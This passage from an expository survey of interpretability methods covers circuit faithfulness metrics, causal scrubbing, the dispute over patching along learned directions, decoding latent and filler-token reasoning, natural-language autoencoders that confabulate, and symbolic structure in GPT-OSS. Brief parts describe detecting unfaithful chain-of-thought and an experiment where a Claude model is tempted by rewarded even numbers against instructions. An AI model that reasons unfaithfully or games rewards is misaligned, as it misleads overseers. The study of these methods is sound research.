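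Researchers judge such a circuit by three criteria. It is faithful, in the narrow sense used in this field, if it does the task about as well on its own as the whole model does. It is complete if it includes everything that contributes to the behaviour, including backups. In the indirect-object task, for example, GPT-2 small has backup heads that can do much the same job as the three copying heads. A circuit that omits these backups may do well until someone removes the copying heads from both the circuit and the model, after which only the model recovers. A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. Minimality has to be a separate requirement because the whole network is always a faithful and complete circuit.

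The 2022 study measured faithfulness by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The whole model averaged about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. The circuit kept 87 per cent of that difference when everything outside it was disabled.

To disable a component, researchers have to replace its output with something else. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three different names, with none repeated. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how much such choices matter. They compared seven earlier studies and found no two used the same method. When they retested the indirect-object circuit, cutting connections between components gave much higher scores than disabling whole components. Scores fell when they replaced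 outputs with values from a single other sentence instead of an average, or when they disabled components at every position in the text. The version closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues described had a median score well over 100 per cent, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the percentages were calculated. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave much higher scores. Scores for single sentences also varied, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit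 matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Some of these choices change the question being tested. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what proportion of the characters so far are x. One connection carries only the position of each character. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input, but replacing it with zero removes the positions and the model fails. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether keeping track of positions is part of the task. Earlier researchers had judged three automatic search methods against the circuit that replacement with zeros requires, and all three fell short. After Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections, all three perfectly matched the circuit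 that fits the replacements the searches themselves used.

Other differences, such as how many sentences are averaged over, have no such justification. A circuit score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method used to compute it, much as a predictive score is hard to interpret without a list of the input changes it covers.

A circuit can also include unnecessary connections. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested six published circuits for whether they preserved the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour was localised in them and whether they were minimal. Two of the circuits approximated the model almost as well with a fifth of their connections removed.

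A stricter test checks an explanation's claims about each part of a circuit. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* starts from the idea that a hypothesis about a network implies which internal states one could swap without affecting its behaviour. The tester makes all these swaps at random and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. In the network that compares pairs, the hypothesis is that p₁ and p₂ matter only through whether the two values in the first pair are equal. The values 1 and 0 should then be interchangeable with 0 and 1, since both mean that the pair differs, and swapping them leaves every answer unchanged. If the hypothesis were instead that these units matter only through the value of x₁, which is false, the tester could replace the 1 and 0 from input (1, 0, 1, 1) with the 0 and 0 from (1, 1, 1, 1). This changes the answer from no to yes, so that hypothesis fails.

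Vague hypotheses pass causal scrubbing easily. The hypothesis that every detail of every state matters allows no swaps at all, so the model's behaviour cannot change. A good result is therefore more meaningful for a specific hypothesis. Computation is another limit, because the number of paths through a transformer grows exponentially with its number of layers, and Miller and colleagues note that following each path separately is often impractical.

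### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues argue that patching along a direction can succeed even when the network does not use that direction. The patch may open a pathway that is normally dormant. Their example is a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

- h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
- output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should, while patching h₁ or h₂ alone leaves it at 1. But patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ also changes the output to 5. This patch splits the difference in h₁ equally between h₁ and h₂, so the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output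 is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that stores which of the two names comes first, once in the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for this MLP. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average, which was the aim.

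| What the patch replaced | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that cannot reach the output, and replacing the whole state slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, and the direction also closely matched the one the copying heads are most sensitive to, so the researchers accept it as faithful. In their most informative check, they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. The search then found a direction with an even stronger effect, although random weights contain no learned information about names.

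Wu and colleagues, who include developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" and regard these as ordinary facts about how networks represent information. They argue that h₃, the one unit in the small network that everyone agrees causes the output, would also fail the test of removing the disconnected part of a direction. Part of h₃'s direction has no effect on the output, because a change in h₃ can cancel a change in h₂. When they remove this part, the patch raises the output only from 1 to 1.8.

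This argument depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length, as Wu and colleagues do. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1. The patch then raises the output to 5, the full effect, although Wu and colleagues say rescaling would make the problem worse. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 when rescaled, because the two remaining parts point the same way in a network with only one output. The small network therefore cannot show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves call its division into faithful, disconnected and dormant directions artificial, because a rotation of the hidden layer would swap these directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

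Wu and colleagues' other criticisms are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. A patch can remove half of the model's preference without changing its answer, for example by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that such an effect matters, because several components often share a job and three with effects of this size could together change the answer. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction is likely to fit only that pair, and that the algorithm it matches merely returns the source's answer.

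The two groups largely agree on the measurements. In their own search, Wu and colleagues also found the position of the names in the residual stream after layer 8, with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 70 per cent, and found almost nothing in the MLP.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare patching each learned direction with patching the whole state at the same place. Patching the whole state involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on from there. They prove that when a state is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the others push the output back. In the three-unit network, patching h₁ and h₂ together has no effect. Patching along the direction halfway between them raises the output by 4,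 and patching along the perpendicular direction within the same two units lowers it by 4.

The experiments covered 14 language models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, directions found with the usual training objective had more effect than the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The median effect for each model was between 1.64 and 3 times that of the whole state. Under that objective, the search keeps scoring better as it makes the desired answer more likely. Changing only the objective, so that the search aimed to match the effect of replacing the whole input, brought the median result within 3 per cent of that target.

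They also tested the six smallest models at every second layer and at the last state before the output. Learned directions had more effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, the learned directions changed the output although patching the whole state had no significant effect in the intended direction, even when another part of the sentence was patched with it. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole input.

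These results support the practical warning from Makelov and colleagues, because a patch can work at a place through which the network passes almost nothing. They also partly support the reply, since much of the excess comes from how researchers train the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz distinguish a map of where interventions succeed from a map of the route the network itself uses, and leave open which one researchers should want. Someone who wants to steer a model may need only the first, but a faithful explanation of what the model did needs the second, so any effect of a learned direction beyond what the whole state can produce should not count as evidence. The whole-state patch cannot replace the search, however, because it swaps everything in the state at once and so cannot show which variable made the difference.

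## The view that a faithful explanation matches the model's intermediate steps

The algorithm for comparing pairs of objects passed every interchange test, although nothing in it corresponds to the hand-built network's second hidden layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard, under which an explanation should follow the network from input to output without gaps and describe each stage correctly.

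### The explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the idea that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour. A network that handles inputs that were not in its training data must have learned regularities in that data, and the computations that use those regularities are the reason for its outputs. They call the ideal description of these computations the ur-explanation. They also argue that each network has only one ur-explanation, a claim that depends on how freely one may translate the network's states.

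A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. Let xᵢ be the network's state at layer i, and sᵢ the state the explanation gives for that layer. The explanation is explanatorily faithful, over a stated range of inputs, to the extent that sᵢ matches xᵢ at every layer. The table of 1,000 stored answers is behaviourally faithful to the three-digit adder, but it has no intermediate states to compare, so on this view it does not explain how the network adds.

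Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that how close the match has to be depends on what the explanation is for. Guaranteeing that a system is safe requires more precision than steering it. A harder problem is that the explanation's states are expressions such as a + b, while the network's are lists of numbers. Comparing them requires translating one into the other, and the definition doesn't include a rule for doing this.

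The definition also compares only states, not the influences between them. An explanation of the three-number adder that begins with a + b matches the network's first unit, even though that unit has no effect on the output. Elsewhere in their paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi rule this out by requiring the causal structure of the explanation to match the network's at each stage. They also adopt Harding's three conditions for a state to represent a property. A probe must be able to predict the property from the state, removing that information must make the network worse at its task, and patching it into another run must be able to make the network treat the input as having the property. The adder's first unit does not represent a + b by this standard, because neither removing nor patching its value changes the output. These additions apply the causal view's tests to every step.

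### What a decoded derivation has to establish

Decoding a series of states into a symbolic derivation is one way to give such an explanation. If the output is wrong, the derivation can show which step failed. But it describes how the network reached its output only if four claims are true:

- A decoder can read each expression from one of the network's states.
- The expressions form a valid derivation, so each follows from earlier ones by a stated rule.
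- The states occur in the right order, each before the ones whose expressions depend on it.
- Each state helps cause the next one that depends on it, and the last helps cause the output.

Anyone can check whether a derivation is valid without looking at the network, so validity alone is not evidence about the network. However, a valid derivation looks much more like an explanation than a list of unrelated readings does.

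Consider a network that takes two numbers, a and b, and returns twice their sum:

- h₁ = a + b, h₂ = a and h₃ = b
- k = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 2 × h₃
- output = k

On the input (2, 3), the first layer holds h₁ = 5 along with 2 and 3, and the second holds k = 10. A decoder can read 5 from the first layer and 10 from the second, which gives the derivation "2 + 3 = 5, and 2 × 5 = 10". This derivation is valid and its steps are in the right order, and the same is true for every other input. If someone changes h₁ from 5 to 9 during the run, the derivation predicts that k will be 18, but k stays at 10 because the network doubles each input number separately and then adds the results.

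A network can also compute the steps in a different order from the one in the explanation. Another network might compute 2a + 2b in its first layer and halve it in its second to get a + b. A decoder would find the same two expressions, but the supposed conclusion would come before the step that leads to it.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, make a similar point formally about driving models that write out their reasoning before they act. The model describes the scene, justifies a move, names a manoeuvre and then produces a path for the car. They check five pairs of these stages for consistency and prove that, given a perfect judge of consistency, all five pairs will be consistent if the model computes its action from the written reasoning. The reverse does not hold, because the model may compute a consistent path without using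 the reasoning. An intervention could reveal this, since overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" should make the car turn right if the path depends on the reasoning.

Their causal condition is stricter than a derivation needs. It requires each stage to pass on everything that later stages use, as in a chain, but many derivations branch. To work out 10 × 3 + 5 × 8, for example, a model can compute 30 and 40 without either result influencing the other.

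### A single step in two-hop questions

The simplest case has one intermediate step. A model asked which country the director of the film *Persona* came from can first identify the director, Ingmar Bergman (the bridge entity), and then his country, Sweden. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) had four language models answer such questions and then explain their answers. A separate model picked out the bridge entity from each explanation. To see whether the answering model had held that entity internally, the researchers inserted the model's internal states into a different prompt, which led it to describe them in words. They counted an explanation as faithful if the entity it named appeared in at least one of these descriptions.

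They also checked for the correct bridge entity, whatever the explanation said:

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Correct entity found, right answers | Correct entity found, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 48.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 58.5% | 44.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 64.9% | 46.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 52.9% | 29.6% |

Even when the models answered correctly, their states contained the expected entity only 48 to 65 per cent of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models may have linked the film directly to the country, or reached the answer by some other route. The decoder may also have missed entities that were there. Containing the entity did not guarantee a correct answer, since the smallest model's states contained it almost as often when the model was wrong. Many of that model's failures therefore probably came in the second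 step.

This test shows only that a decoder can read the entity. A model might represent "Bergman" and still reach "Sweden" by a shortcut, and the researchers did not intervene to check whether it did. They did intervene in a second test, on the classification of news articles and legal documents, but the explanations in that test listed concepts rather than steps. The researchers erased the direction for each concept that an explanation mentioned and measured the effect on the model's confidence. For correct predictions, between 53 and 96 per cent of the concepts passed on average, depending on the model and dataset.

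The steps of longer explanations are harder to match with states one by one. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, instead look for an overall pattern. They translate states from different layers and stages of a chain of thought into words, and train a classifier to recognise chains that two benchmarks label as unfaithful. Its balanced accuracy averaged about 0.74, compared with 0.5 for guessing and about 0.65 for the best earlier methods. Unfaithful reasoning therefore seems to be partly detectable from the states, but the classifier does not identify which written step, if any, describes which state.

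### Computation across filler tokens

Some language models answer better when a row of dots separates the question from the answer. These dots, called filler tokens, contain no readable reasoning. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied this effect in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent. On questions that add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, accuracy rose only from 21 to 24 per cent.

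The researchers read the states at the dots by passing them through the part of the model that normally turns its final state into a word. For the two-fact questions, the first number was most readable at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model was right, their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. Both numbers were still there when the model was wrong, but the sum was missing. This suggests that the model had recalled the facts and failed to add them, which no one could have learned from the dots themselves or the wrong answer.

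These readings required knowing the right numbers in advance. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a second procedure that needs only the states. It reads words at every filler position in the later half of the layers, subtracts each word's average score over all questions, adds up what remains and keeps the 50 highest-scoring words. The intermediate values were among the top two candidates in 35 to 85 per cent of correctly answered questions, depending on the task and model. When other language models judged the full list of 50, the best one recovered the values in 82 to 94 per cent.

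Part of this improvement came from the judge's own knowledge. For DeepSeek's two-fact questions, the judge named both numbers 82.3 per cent of the time, but only 36.4 per cent when it saw the numbers without the accompanying words. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge uses words such as the names of elements to choose among the numbers on the list. But when they replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, the judge still named both correct numbers in 39.2 per cent of cases, so it must have worked out at least some of them from the other entries. The judge added almost nothing on the systems of equations, which offer no such clues, but the correct value was still among the top two candidates about 82 per cent of the time.

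Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the answer depends on these states. They took pairs of two-fact questions that shared one number and differed in the other, and copied the stored information at the filler positions from the first run into the second. This raised the first run's answer from 88th to 18th place in the second run's ranking of possible answers. Copying only the 12 positions where the differing number was readable produced 93 per cent of this rise, while copying the other 41 moved the answer by 12 places.

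This is good evidence that the readable numbers, or something stored with them, help cause the answer. It does not confirm the whole derivation, because the experiment did not test whether the numbers affect the answer through the readable sum. The effect was also partial. In a simpler task with one fact, copying the states made the model give the other run's answer outright only 13 per cent of the time.

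### Steps in latent reasoning

Researchers have also trained models to reason without writing out their reasoning. In two designs, Coconut and CODI, the model feeds its final-layer state back in as its next input instead of turning it into a word, and repeats this a fixed number of times before it answers. Researchers call these states latent tokens. Since each one feeds directly into the next position, they are a natural place to look for a sequence of steps.

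In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained small models of both kinds with six latent tokens each. They first cut the reasoning short to check whether the models needed these tokens. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no latent tokens. A derivation decoded from those tokens would have described states that the models rarely needed to reach their answers.

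The tokens did matter for arithmetic word problems. One problem asks how long Carmen spends solving 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected derivation is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe listed the ten words closest to each latent token and searched backwards from the answer, requiring the numbers used in each step to appear before its result. In Carmen's problem, 3 and 10 ranked high at one position and 30 came top at the next. Later, 5 and 8 appeared just before 40, and 70 came last. Depending on the model, the search found a complete derivation for 65 to 93 per cent of correct answers, and less often for incorrect ones.

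The search covers reading, validity and order together, although it was easier because the researchers knew what to look for and accepted several solutions to most problems. They also developed a method that does not need a known solution. It proposes a step and checks it by altering the question. Changing the time Carmen spent on a crossword to 20 minutes, for example, should change the value at one position from 30 to 60. This method found a derivation for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones. It shows that a state depends on the question as the step predicts, but not that one state causes another, because altering the question may change both separately.

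The same limit applies to *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026). The paper found that a simple linear map recovers written reasoning steps from latent tokens, and it described the tokens as faithful encodings of those steps.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one latent token at a time to zero and let the model continue. On arithmetic problems, this changed the answer in roughly 10 to 20 per cent of cases or more for several models, and zeroing a middle step often had the largest effect. On common-sense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10 per cent of answers. They also measured how strongly changing one step affected the answer the model would give if stopped at a later step. In models that write out their reasoning, most of the influence passed from each step to the next. In latent reasoning, it often skipped steps, and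 in Coconut it frequently went from an early step straight to the last.

This counts against reading latent tokens as a simple chain, but not necessarily against the decoded derivations. In Carmen's problem, the 30 should affect only the final sum, not the second multiplication. To settle this, researchers would have to compare the measured influences with the dependencies in the derivation for the same problem. Setting a state to zero is also a cruder intervention than patching in a state from a real run.

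### Decoders that write natural language

A decoder that returns numbers or single words can express only simple steps, so researchers have trained language models to describe internal states in full sentences. Such a decoder can add content of its own. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) describes one that turned latent steps into correct arithmetic but sometimes wrote "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters". These errors did not affect the arithmetic and were easy to notice because the original problem was available. If a decoder invents a reasoning step, there is no original text to check it against.

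In a natural language autoencoder, two language models work together. The verbalizer receives an internal state and writes a short description, and the reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such pairs on three of Anthropic's Claude models. Both parts first learned from summaries of the text that preceded each state. Further training then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to a small reconstruction error. The researchers measure success by the variance explained:

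- variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the states from their mean)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and always guessing the average state scores 0. The Claude autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good score shows that the description contains enough information to identify the state, at least for this reconstructor. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the score does not show whether the description is true. Suppose a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half to identify the state. Replacing the second half with a false account would then change the score only as much as the new wording changes the reconstruction. An intervention on the state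 could distinguish the two accounts, because they predict different effects.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from a related method, by Chalnev, were enough to pick the right state out of 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as a sign that the cycle from state to text and back was working, not that the descriptions were good.

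Descriptions can be very useful for identification while containing many false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Given only a description, a separate model picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. Yet the original text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the descriptions. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description instead gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other inventions. Some unsupported claims may still reflect something in the network's state, such as a guess about what comes next, so these figures are not error rates for what the descriptions say about the network, but they do show that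 a fluent and specific claim deserves little trust by itself.

Reconstruction error depends only weakly on whether an explanation's claims are true. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims about the text, removing a true claim raised the error more than removing a false one. Removing a false claim on a related subject also raised it more than removing an irrelevant one. Both patterns were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

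Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and testing the resulting hypotheses in other ways, such as by editing a description. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description of its state mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", reconstructed a state from each version of the description and added the difference to the model's actual state. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, the model had been asked for an odd number but had information that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made it choose odd numbers more often.

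These edits are interventions, so they support the claim that the described states affect the output. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that the second result does not establish what the state is. The edit might have the same effect whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain kind of answer. The researchers therefore go beyond what the experiment shows when they treat the result as evidence of a belief.

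Even an accurate description of one state leaves out how the network gets from that state to the next. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao adapted the method to describe the change between two states, using a small model with 24 layers. The descriptions covered the change across all the layers at once, and the reconstructor recovered about half of the variance in that change. Hao then checked whether each of 100 descriptions made a plausible prediction about the next word and correctly identified which words the layers had made more or less likely. Only 20 passed both checks, and 24 failed both. Predictions computed from the reconstructed change matched the model's top prediction for the next word 29.5 per cent of the time.

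## Evidence that network states can be replaced by symbolic structures

A decoder may translate only part of a network's state, or add things that the state does not contain. Researchers can also work in the opposite direction by writing down a symbolic structure, turning it into a list of numbers with a fixed formula, and replacing the network's own state with that list. If the network behaves as before, the list contained everything the rest of the network needed.

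In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) ran this test on networks ranging from small list processors to large language models. Their results are the strongest experimental case so far for describing network states as symbolic structures. The test is stricter than probing. In the three-number adder, a probe can read a + b from the first hidden unit, but a replacement state containing only that value would give the wrong output.

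### Fillers, roles and the formula

Many researchers assume that a network represents several concepts at once by adding together their vectors (lists of numbers). If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. A network that distinguishes these sentences must also represent which word is in which position.

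The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation as a way to represent symbolic structures in neural networks. At the time, critics such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor were arguing that neural networks were unsuited to structured symbols. Smolensky's method pairs each element of a structure, called a filler, with its position, called a role. In "cats chase dogs", the fillers are the three words and the roles are subject, verb and object.

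Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Their tensor product, f ⊗ r, is a table of every number in f multiplied by every number in r. Adding the tables for all the pairs gives one table for the whole structure. McCoy and colleagues then multiply this by a matrix W and add a constant vector b, which produces a vector of the size the network uses:

- state = W(sum of f ⊗ r over all filler-role pairs) + b

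Their simplest example encodes pairs of letters, with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3. Let the role vectors be [1, 0] for first place and [0, 1] for second place, and suppose that W and b change nothing. The pair CA is then:

- 3 × [1, 0] + 1 × [0, 1] = [3, 0] + [0, 1] = [3, 1]

The pair AC would be [1, 3], so the encoding preserves order. To change CA into BA, subtract "C in first place" and add "B in first place":

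- [3, 1] − [3, 0] + [2, 0] = [2, 1]

In a trained network, the structure would not be so easy to see. Suppose that W turns [x, y] into [x + y, y − x], and b adds 10 to the first number. CA becomes [14, −2] and BA becomes [13, −1], and both numbers now depend on both letters. The edit still works, because "C in first place" contributes [3, −3] and "B in first place" contributes [2, −2]:

- [14, −2] − [3, −3] + [2, −2] = [13, −1]

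### A network that reverses lists

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. Their first example is a small network that reverses lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. One half of the network reads the list and produces a single state of 64 numbers. The other half writes the reversed list using only that state. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule for assigning a role to each letter.
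2. Fit the formula by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until its results are as close as possible to the network's own states on 50,000 lists.
3. For each of 5,000 new lists, calculate a state from the formula and give it to the writing half in place of the real one.
4. Count how often the network writes the whole reversed list correctly.

The fitting step uses only the network's states and never its outputs, so the formula is not trained to produce the right answers.

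The researchers trained ten copies of the network from different random starting weights, and all ten reversed every unseen list correctly. They then compared five role schemes:

| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles | Accuracy with replaced states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way position | second from left, third from right | 21 | at least 99.98% in all ten networks |
| Position from the right | third from right | 6 | nearly as high |
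| Position from the left | second from left | 6 | low |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 | lower than two-way position |
| No order | present | 1 | low |

An accuracy of 99.98 per cent means one failure in 5,000 lists. The failure of the order-free scheme confirms that the state has to encode where the letters are as well as which ones are present. The neighbour scheme has far more parameters than the two-way scheme but does worse, so having many roles is not enough.

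The formula could easily have failed, because it strictly constrains the states. For example, if positions are counted from the left, the state for Q M Z, minus the state for Q S, plus the state for V S, must equal the state for V M Z. Nothing in the network's design guarantees that its states meet such constraints.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with three tasks and four network designs, including transformers. Two-way positions gave an average accuracy above 99 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3 per cent in the other. The order-free scheme failed in all twelve, but it did reasonably well when they trained networks to sort letters alphabetically. This is a useful check on the method, since sorting does not depend on the letters' original order.

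### Sentences in seven language models

A large language model computes a separate state for each word or punctuation mark at every layer, so it has no single state for a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the state at the full stop would summarise the sentence, because it is the first state that can depend on all of the sentence. They tested this at five layers in each of seven models: Gemma 3 27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia 12B, Qwen3 14B, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B.

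They first trained a separate small transformer, the reader, to write out the preceding text from the state at the full stop. It was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It usually reproduced more than 85 per cent of word lists and more than half of complex sentences, counting only exact matches.

The researchers then gave states computed from the formula to the reader. The reader's accuracy remained perfect for simple sentences and was about the same as before for lists. For complex sentences, two-way positions worked better than grammatical roles, even when the reader's task was to produce a grammatical analysis. The states at full stops therefore seem to encode mainly word order.

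For complex sentences, the reader often did better with the formula's states than with the real ones. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the reader's accuracy was 71 per cent with the real states and 96 per cent with the formula's. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real states contain a noisy version of the symbolic structure and that the formula provides a clean one. They take this as evidence that language models are approximately but not exactly symbolic.

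The formula has an advantage because it calculates its state from the sentence itself, so it always starts with the right words in the right places. The higher score is good evidence that the reader relies on this kind of structure. But the formula doesn't describe the real state accurately, since it changes the reader's result from wrong to right for at least about a quarter of the sentences.

### GPT-OSS on six tasks

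The reader was also a new network, so its success did not show that the language models themselves use these structures. McCoy and colleagues addressed this by replacing states inside GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and letting the model produce its own answers. They used six tasks:

| Task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
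| Running code | a function that puts Q at the front of the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The spy helped the poet. | The spy helps the poet. |
| Yes/no question | The spy would help the poet. | Would the spy help the poet? |

They fitted one formula for each of the 25 layers of states they studied. In every layer, they then replaced the states at all positions that could differ between questions, leaving only those for the fixed instructions and examples unchanged.

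The most successful role scheme assumed that each state encodes the current word and all earlier words in the question. Its roles were specific to the task, such as "subject noun" or "second number". Each role also included the state's position, so the subject noun had one role in the state at the verb and another in the state at the object. Schemes that assumed each state encodes only its own word did worse.

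GPT-OSS was almost as accurate with these roles as with its own states. The largest average gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. The unaltered model scored 76 per cent on syllogisms, 94 per cent on passives and above 96 per cent on the other four tasks.

These figures compare the number of correct answers and don't measure agreement with the original model. GPT-OSS gets about a quarter of the syllogisms wrong, and a formula might produce the same score with different mistakes. To be behaviourally faithful, it must reproduce the model's mistakes too. The distinction matters less on tasks where the model is nearly always right, since two nearly perfect sets of answers must mostly agree.

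### Editing one filler or role

Replacing entire states does not show that a network responds to the separate parts of a structure, so McCoy and colleagues also edited the network's own states. As in the change from CA to BA above, they subtracted the formula's vector for one filler-role pair and added its vector for another. For example, GPT-OSS should answer −14 when given −2 + 3 × −4, and −34 after an edit that changes the 3 to an 8. Edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time.

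Across 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, the average accuracy was 90.3 per cent. In the small list-processing networks, the edits worked almost every time.

Some edits kept the filler and changed its role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers moved "polite" from the object to the subject, so that the model would respond as if the sentence were about polite economists. In the present-tense task, such moves worked 98.0 per cent of the time for adjectives, 89.2 per cent for phrases such as "near the doctor", and 95.8 per cent for relative clauses, although moving a relative clause could also require a verb to change from singular to plural.

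Such an edit might only change a word's place in the sequence, rather than its grammatical role. To check, the researchers compared two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

Moving "popular" to "librarian" shifts it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences, but the grammatical change differs. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence would also work on the other. In the clearest of eight comparisons, the correct edits always worked and the exchanged ones never did. In the least clear, the exchanged edits still worked 39 and 61 per cent of the time, compared with at least 98 per cent for the correct ones. The edits therefore change grammatical roles, although part of their effect in some sentences seems to come from word order.

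Because DISCOVER fits its vectors to the network's states without using the effects of edits, each edit is an independent test of the formula. This makes the results less vulnerable to the objection about dormant pathways than those from distributed alignment search.

However, the edits were very broad. McCoy and colleagues assumed that every later state also encodes the edited word, so they changed all of those states at every layer. When they changed only the states at the word's own position, replacing a word usually still worked, but moving one worked much less well. This suggests that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mainly at its own position and spreads information about structure over several positions. Because the full edits are similar to changing the question itself, they show that the model uses the structure, but not which states influence which others.

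### Pairs withheld from the fit

A network could distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats" without systematically combining fillers and roles. For example, it might have one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object".

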